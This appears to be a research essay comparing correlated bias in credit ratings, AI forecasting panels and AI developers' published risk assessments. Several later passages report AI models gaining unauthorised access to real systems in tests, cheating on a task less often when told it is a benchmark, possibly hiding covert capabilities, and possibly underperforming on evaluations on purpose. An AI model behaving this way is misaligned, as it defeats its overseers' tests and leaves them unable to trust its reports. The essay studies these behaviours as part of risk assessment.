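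Other evidence suggests that the error was not entirely honest. Some specialists had warned in 2003 that such models underestimated how widely defaults could spread in a downturn. A Senate report quoted internal emails in which agency staff doubted that their ratings would "hold", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*. The emails also showed that the agencies had delayed stricter criteria. The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

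The best evidence that the error was not purely honest is that Standard & Poor's did not follow its own rules. Griffin and Tang found that only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs completed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's published AAA standard for default risk. Most met only the AA standard. They calculated that if the agency had followed its model and standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight notches lower.

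That calculation also shows that the fees explain only part of the failure. By White's figures, most of the AAA tranches from 2005 to 2007 fell below BBB, so a strict agency using the same model would still have rated many of them too high. The two sets of CDOs are not identical, and some of the adjustments may have been honest misjudgements. Still, a reasonable reading is that flawed models explain why so many ratings collapsed together, and that the fees made the ratings more generous than even those models justified.

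Jiang and colleagues measured a much smaller effect on ordinary bonds, a fifth of a category. The pressure was probably greater for mortgage securities, because they were more complex and a few large banks brought the agencies much repeat business. An estimate of payment bias from one market may therefore be far too low for another.

### What later rules changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for issuers to disclose which agencies they had asked for ratings. Disclosure addresses shopping but not catering. European rules encouraged more competition between agencies. Griffin and colleagues warned that, without other safeguards, more competition could lower the quality of ratings, since competition for issuers' fees was part of the problem. They also reported doubts that an official US study in 2012 would lead to much reform.

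Issuers still pay for most ratings. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, two committees advising the US Securities and Exchange Commission were examining whether issuers should pay, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. During the pandemic, about 8% of AAA-rated tranches of securities backed by corporate loans did not meet Standard & Poor's own modelling criteria. That is far better than Griffin and Tang's figures for earlier CDOs, but the securities and the test are different, so the comparison is weak evidence that ratings have improved. A low default rate in good years would not prove it either, because ratings also seemed to perform well in the 1990s.

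### How far AI developers resemble the agencies

AI developers share the features that mattered most in the ratings case. They use similar methods, each gains if the step being assessed goes ahead, and a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one. If they saw one another's risk estimates before publishing their own, the stricter companies might move towards the more lenient ones, as Standard & Poor's did. Collecting the estimates before any developer sees the others' would help prevent this, unless a company already knew roughly what its competitors would say.

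The agencies rated other firms' products for a fee that was tiny compared with the value of the deal. A developer assesses its own product, so it has more at stake and knows more about what it is assessing. Issuers chose among the agencies' ratings. Nobody chooses among developers' estimates in this way, but a developer can choose among outside evaluators. If those evaluators rely on developers for money or access to models, they could face the same pressure to be lenient that the agencies did.

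A catastrophe would also harm the developers, which gives them a reason for caution that rating fees did not give the agencies. It is hard to measure how much this offsets the gains from proceeding. Researchers could detect the effect of payment on ratings because two agencies rated the same bonds, one of them changed who paid on a known date, and investors could later count the defaults. No developer has made a comparable switch, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check developers' estimates against.

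## Forecasting panels on AI progress and AI catastrophe

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe, but many of the people who made them also predicted how fast AI would improve, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The results show how correlated a panel's errors about AI are when most of its members have nothing to gain from a particular answer.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions) and 80 were experts. The experts typically studied catastrophic risks in universities, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

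Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Everyone still gave individual forecasts after each stage, and the Forecasting Research Institute pooled them by taking the median of each group. Some questions will stay open for decades. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers tested bonuses for arguing persuasively and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

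The two groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%, according to figures from *The Economist* in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

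Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of debate hardly narrowed the gap and that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

### Both groups expected slower progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

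| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

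Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved the gold-medal result in July 2025, each solving five of the Olympiad's six problems. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These forecasters therefore had no general tendency to underrate new technology.

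### The later panel made the same mistake

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters every month (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The panel's members knew how fast AI had recently improved, but their forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

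One question was about the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR tracks this figure, which was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that the panel had expected to take about eight months had happened within three weeks.

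Forecasts of when AI would solve major mathematics problems were years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists this solution among the advances that almost nobody predicted.

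Some panels have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* surveyed 421 people, many of whom expected powerful AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. They were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. But they forecast 60% on a test of computer use, compared with an actual score of 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. The comparison with the 2022 tournament is loose, because forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, but it suggests that the size of a panel's shared error depends on whom the organisers invite.

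### What pooling removed and what it left

Over the tournament's 38 questions, the pooled forecast (the median) was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84% of the people whose forecasts went into it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the pooled forecast was more accurate than extending the current trend, and only weak evidence that it was more accurate than predicting no change. These simple methods suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, extending a trend takes no expertise, so the panel's combined knowledge added little.

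Comparing the two groups partly shows how much of the error is shared, which the institute's scores do not separate from individual error. Taking each group's median has already removed much of its members' individual errors. If the remaining errors were unrelated between groups, averaging the two medians would cancel about half the remaining squared error. For hydrogen, the average of the medians is $4.00, which misses by $3.50. The groups' own medians missed by $3.00 and $4.00, so their average squared error was 12.5, compared with 12.25 for the combined figure, a reduction of 2%.

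The same calculation for the four AI questions gives less than 1%. Part of the remaining error on these questions is chance, because even a perfect forecaster cannot give 100% to an uncertain event. But the groups can hardly correct each other when both are on the same side of the truth. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for METR's measure were only six minutes apart, but this agreement was not evidence that either group was right.

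Individual members can avoid a shared error, though often only in part. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and rose to 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 6 hours on METR's measure by the end of 2026, about twice what most members expected, and in October he thought this forecast was on track.

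Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, did even better with forecasts he made outside the panel. In July 2022 he published full probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those distributions, close to the middle. A decision maker who trusted Steinhardt over the tournament would have been better informed about both tests, but would have needed a reason in 2022 to prefer his forecasts.

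### One fast trend, or a lasting bias?

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 2.3%, 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in AI raised all four scores. If the gold medal, which had the 2.3% probability, could only happen alongside the other three results, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 43. For the experts, the figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The evidence against either group could therefore be anywhere from mild to very strong, depending on how closely the outcomes were linked.

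Todd's account of the later misses shows how one uncertainty can cause errors in many forecasts. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last or the old one would return. Todd often forecast something halfway between. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but it meant that those forecasts would all be too low if the fast trend continued and all too high if the slow one returned. Such errors may be correlated noise or a lasting bias, and we can't tell which from a single case, just as we can't from a single election night.

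The gold medal was partly luck as well. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Five solutions were just enough for gold. If the set had included one more very hard problem, the question might have stayed open for another year, and the forecasts would have looked more accurate even though the forecasters knew no more about AI.

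The evidence for a lasting bias is that forecasters kept missing after they had a chance to learn from earlier misses. Forecasts of AI progress were too slow in the tournament in 2022, the survey of researchers in 2024, and LEAP in both 2025 and 2026. The METR forecast is the strongest evidence of these, because the panel made it when the recent acceleration was already visible. Together, the misses amount to more than one independent observation, but far fewer than the dozens of questions involved.

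Two facts weaken the case. First, forecasts of AI have not all erred in one direction. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Second, any tally made in mid-2026 will exaggerate how many forecasts for the end of the year are too low, because underestimates can be identified sooner than overestimates. If a panel predicts that AI will score 50% by the end of 2026, a score of 60% in June shows that the forecast was too low, but no score in June could show that it was too high.

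Adjusting a panel's forecasts of AI benchmarks slightly upwards would therefore be sensible, but the size of the adjustment should be treated as uncertain. A correction of this kind would have made the tournament's climate forecasts worse.

### An error without a motive

Unlike the rating agencies, the tournament's forecasters had no fees to gain by skewing their estimates. Some experts may have had a stake in AI through their employers, but the superforecasters, most of whom had no such stake, were less accurate. People can make the same errors simply because they draw on the same history. Many forecasters in 2022 had seen decades of failed predictions about AI and expected new ones to fail too.

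Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, despite their stake in the outcome, were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress and came closer than most superforecasters or researchers. They also knew about work that outsiders had not seen. A company that wants investors may talk up how capable its models will become, and it may also want to believe that those models are safe. Its record in forecasting progress is therefore weak evidence of how biased it is about safety.

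Underestimating AI progress can also lead to underestimating danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes risk forecasts from a group of four AI models, which the institute began publishing that year. The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, that estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. The models estimated this effect themselves, and they may be wrong. If the factor is roughly right, panels that keep underestimating progress will tend to underestimate near-term risk, even if no panelist wants a low number.

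### What the gap on catastrophe reveals

Experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.1%, so they cannot both have been right. The two estimates are 1.85 units apart in log-odds. Whatever the true probability was, at least one group missed it by half that distance or more, so its odds were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5. If the true probability was 30%, both groups missed by more than this minimum, the experts by 1.1 units and the superforecasters by 3.0.

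The midpoint of the two estimates in log-odds is 5.1%. Using it avoids relying entirely on the worse group, but when groups are far apart, the result depends heavily on the pooling rule. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. The plain average is 10%, while the average in log-odds is 1.7%. The two estimates alone give no basis for choosing between these rules. Taking the median of all participants doesn't solve the problem either, because it depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each side.

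Past accuracy does not show which group's risk estimates are more reliable. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. Experts did better on AI progress, but this may not support their higher risk estimate. They expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

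How each group formed may also have shaped its estimate. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may reflect different general views of how dangerous the world is.

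Later panels have added estimates without settling the dispute. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. That is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, although AI had advanced faster than either panel expected. The two panels were made up of different people answering similar questions, so the drop does not necessarily mean that anyone became less worried. The estimate from the four AI models was 12.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically tied with superforecasters on a forecasting test by July 2026. But if skill on ordinary questions did not show which people to trust about catastrophe, it is weak evidence for trusting the models. All four models also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

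More tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and they could help if the two sides predict different results. So far, their predictions are mostly similar. According to a reader's quotation from the institute's 2023 announcement, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both groups make the same prediction for 2030, the result will count equally for or against both, so it won't help resolve their disagreement about 2100.

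## The AI developers' own risk assessments, 2025 to 2026

The forecasting panels asked everyone the same questions and collected numerical answers. AI developers publish separate assessments, which cover different models and different dangers. Most of these assessments give a grade or state whether a model has reached some threshold, so it isn't obvious what could be averaged.

### What the developers publish

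Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed risk assessments. The February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that small groups will use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from AI that automates research as "very low", and the risk from new weapons that could be far deadlier than past ones as "low" but "with substantial uncertainty".

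The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces sabotage with a broader threat, "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Roughly, a model is misaligned when its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic rates this risk as "low".

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both set thresholds for what a model can do. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists one level for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it, and marks both as not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls its thresholds High and Critical.

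METR has assessed several of these companies from outside. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

Stated probabilities are rarer and tend to come from individuals. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one, which the researcher gave after a colleague resigned over similar concerns.

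| Who made the assessment | What it covers | Form | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment of its current models | Grade | "Low" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Automated research by its current models | Grade and threshold | Low risk, threshold not reached |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon's ability to automate or accelerate machine-learning research | Thresholds | Neither reached |
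| METR, 2025 | Whether OpenAI's GPT-5 deliberately did worse on tests than it could | Outside evaluation | Unlikely |
| An Anthropic researcher, 2026 | Whether AI could kill everyone | Probability | More than 10% |

The first and last rows don't contradict each other. The grade is about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, while the researcher's figure is about AI in general, including models nobody has built yet.

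### Why nobody can simply average them

A grade has no agreed numerical value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the August report, thezvi points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Suppose one developer says "very low" and another says "low". An analyst who takes these to mean 0.1% and 1%, and averages them in log-odds, gets 0.3%. Another who takes them to mean 1% and 5% gets 2.3%, seven times as high.

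A threshold gives even less information. "Not reached" could describe a model just short of the threshold or far below it, and it leaves out how well the developer's safeguards would work.

When assessments cover different harms, averaging them is the wrong way to calculate the overall risk. If a company faced four independent threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 3.9%, but the average of the four estimates would be 1%.

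In its February report, Anthropic also distinguishes two kinds of risk. The marginal risk is what its models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. The absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose five companies release similar models that together pose a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the risk would still be 5% if any one of them had not released its model. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, so averaging their reports would give zero instead of 5%.

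### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's grade for misalignment risk stayed nearly the same for almost a year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from models deployed by summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 grade was almost identical. In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also wrote that it would need to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. The grade changed to "low" in August, when the assessment covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model for internal use.

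Anthropic's risk grade did not follow its estimate of the risk. In April, the company thought the risk had risen but left the grade unchanged. In August it raised the grade, even though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said it did so because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the decision.

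In its August argument, Anthropic treats risk as the expected harm from misaligned models after safeguards. The argument covers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the safeguards would miss. Anthropic argues that these factors are small enough to keep the total low.

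Much of Anthropic's evidence is that it looked for severe misalignment and found none. This is weak evidence if the models could have hidden their misalignment. The first claim in the argument is therefore that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The first limitation the report lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

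The estimated risk can depend heavily on one such claim. In an invented example, Anthropic is 95% sure the claim is true. If it is true, the chance of severe misalignment is 1% and the safeguards would fail to stop it 10% of the time, so the risk is 0.1%. If it is false, those figures are 10% and 80%, and the risk is 8%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.2%, which is too low because both factors are high when the claim is false.

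Anthropic's evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests.

According to the same critic, the report's arguments never supported an overall grade of "very low". The report grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in one of its eight claims, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. The critic considers a catastrophe from current models unlikely but leans towards a grade of "medium".

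### What METR agreed with, and what it could see

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk assessments since the 2025 pilot. METR's agreement or disagreement is the closest thing to a second estimate of the same risk.

METR's first review of the automated-research section, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its grade of "very low". Anthropic's models scored so high on the relevant tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement, so the grade rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

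METR reviewed the August report in two stages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the developer's own account can find weak reasoning in it, but they have little chance of finding a relevant fact that the developer left out or never noticed.

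METR had far more access for its work on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

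In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's help with the research. The two judgements are consistent because Anthropic set the threshold as an advance warning of danger.

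In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. By Brinsa's account, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A reader who learned only that the company was below its threshold would not have known how close it was.

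A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed-up itself. Most of the team judged that the company's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about as well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

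Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for these conclusions, and said the details could help other developers speed up. In Brinsa's summary, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

METR's agreement that risk was low is therefore weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be. If METR's errors had a correlation of 0.8 with Anthropic's, the two assessments together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. METR's disagreements are more informative because it reached them using evidence that Anthropic supplied.

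### Why the developers' errors are probably correlated

METR's work for several companies could make their errors more alike. If its methods fail to detect a danger, every developer that relies on them may miss it too.

Developers can also use the same firms to build their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. If several developers used tests with the same fault, they would all misread their results.

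Saturated tests are another common problem. They can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so developers have to rely more on their staff's impressions. Those impressions may differ between companies, which would add noise specific to each one. But staff who read the same research and work with similar models may also be wrong in similar ways.

Anthropic infers that new models are safe partly from its experience with earlier models that it trained in similar ways. In its August report, it lists the weakness in this reasoning: capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If other developers also extrapolate from their past models, such a change could make all their risk estimates wrong at about the same time.

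METR and Anthropic also draw on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities relies on evidence that its models are bad at reasoning they don't write down. If written reasoning became a poor guide to what models were doing, assessments of GPT-5 and Anthropic's models would become less reliable at the same time.

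Some models also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% of those for three slightly older models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

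A small experiment offers tentative evidence that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

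For Fable 5.2, that is a difference of 1.9 units in log-odds, nearly twice the shared optimism in the worked example. It applies to cheating on one task, so it can't be used to correct a catastrophe estimate, but it does show how a test could make a model look safer than it is. If this happened to most developers' models, the developers would share a bias that didn't come from their motives.

Developers also use AI models to help with the assessments, and the reviewing model may overlook the same things as the model under review. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it to review a draft of the misalignment section. The 24-minute review began by pointing out the conflict of interest, and it called the section candid and largely faithful. But it judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic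 had completely redacted an informative incident, according to The Next Web. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A reviewer from the same company can therefore find real faults, but nobody knows which ones it missed.

Finally, developers learn from one another's accidents. By thezvi's account, events at OpenAI prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three incidents, and Anthropic then cited such incidents as the reason for its new grade. This is a sensible use of evidence, but if several companies raised their grades after the same incidents, an analyst who treated each change as separate evidence of danger would count those incidents several times.

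### How many estimates five developers might be worth

Nobody has measured the error correlation among developers, because nobody knows the true risks, but the correlations measured in earlier sections can suggest a range. The table shows what five developers' estimates would be worth at each of those correlations if all five judged the same step.

| Where the correlation comes from | Error correlation | Effective number for five developers |
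|---|---|---|
| AI models on multiple-choice science questions | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| AI judges from different companies | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Polls of US Senate races | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Lower end of the usual range among human experts | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Repeated answers from one AI model | 0.80 | 1.2 |

A range of 1.2 to 2.5 seems reasonable as an illustration. Developers have private evidence about their own models, which would lower the correlation between their estimates if they were judging the same step. Shared evaluators and similar methods would raise it. The range accounts only for noise, not for shared bias.

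### Reasons to expect shared optimism

Every developer has an interest in continuing its work. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its risks were low and that, given this, its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it named was staying in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and making safety practices practical. These benefits may be real, but Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is low enough, and it would have to stop if the risk were too high.

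Optimism could also come from who becomes a developer. Someone who thinks building powerful AI is too dangerous will probably not start a company to build it, so that person's estimate never enters the pool. Bostrom and colleagues raise this kind of selection as a problem for votes.

Suppose many groups of founders consider starting an AI company when the true risk is 5%. Their estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of one unit in log-odds, but only those who estimate the risk below 5% go ahead. Half of them do, and their average log-odds estimate corresponds to a risk of 2.3%. If founders required an estimate below 2%, only 17% would go ahead, and their average would correspond to 1.2%. Selection alone would then give them a shared optimistic bias of about 1.5 log-odds units, even if everyone reasoned honestly.

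Selection continues inside a company when worried employees resign, because a survey of the remaining staff leaves them out. This selection doesn't remove every high estimate, as the researcher who put the risk above 10% shows. Some people also join or found AI companies because they think AI is very dangerous and want careful people to build it, so selection might be weaker than in the example or could even work in the opposite direction.

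A developer can also underestimate risk without any motive to do so, by overlooking a source of it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it has since raised its risk grade for that period from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reports.

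Risk estimates leave out hazards that nobody has noticed. Unnoticed safeguards would make estimates too high, but a company usually knows which safeguards it has built. Developers who work from lists of known dangers may therefore all tend to underestimate risk. Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Developers might also believe one thing and report another, or change the question they're answering. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant uplift but concludes that they don't meet the new definition. The change may be justified, since a more specific threshold can be easier to apply.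 But thezvi expects frontier companies to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and argues that thresholds can't work as commitments if companies do this.

### Reasons to doubt it

Anthropic has also made choices that an optimistic company probably would not make. It raised its misalignment grade further than it thought its arguments required, disclosed the contractor problem, and corrected an old grade. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic had earlier committed to writing sabotage reports for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model was capable enough to need one.

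Some of Anthropic's decisions had a commercial cost. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has no plan to release Model 2, although it is not slowing development broadly. The decision about Model 2 is weaker evidence of caution than the delay, because the model may be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic may not want rivals to learn from it.

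These examples show that a developer's stake in proceeding doesn't always determine what it reports or does. But nearly all of them come from one company, so they can't show that the industry as a whole is unbiased. A company could also act cautiously because it privately thinks the risk is higher than its published grade suggests.

Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, has accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden smaller competitors. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises it. If these critics are right, correcting the developers' estimates for optimism would make them less accurate.

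The two accusations may both be partly right, because they concern different estimates. A company could gain from persuading people that future AI will be extremely powerful and dangerous, and that the model it sells today is safe. It would then tend to overstate risk in forecasts about AI in general and understate it in reports on its own models.

### Whether anyone can measure the bias

As proved earlier, readers can't determine the size or even the direction of a shared bias from the published assessments alone. Grades make the problem harder because two companies may mean different things by "low".

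Researchers can compare developers with outsiders on questions that are easier to check. On research speed, Anthropic's private central estimate of just under 2 was close to METR's later judgement of about 2. Anthropic's estimate shows little sign of optimism, although METR used Anthropic's data and was judging a date three months later. The public wording was more reassuring than the private wording, which suggests that a summary can be more biased than the estimate it describes. That would matter to anyone pooling the published versions.

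The history of Anthropic's grades provides even less evidence. Anthropic raised its misalignment grade from "very low" to "low", but the second assessment covered newer models and later incidents, so the first may have been right when Anthropic made it. The biological-weapons grade is a clearer case of an overly optimistic assessment, because Anthropic revised its view of the same models over the same period. But this is one correction by one company, and the corrected grade is still a judgement, since no one will ever observe how high the risk was in February.
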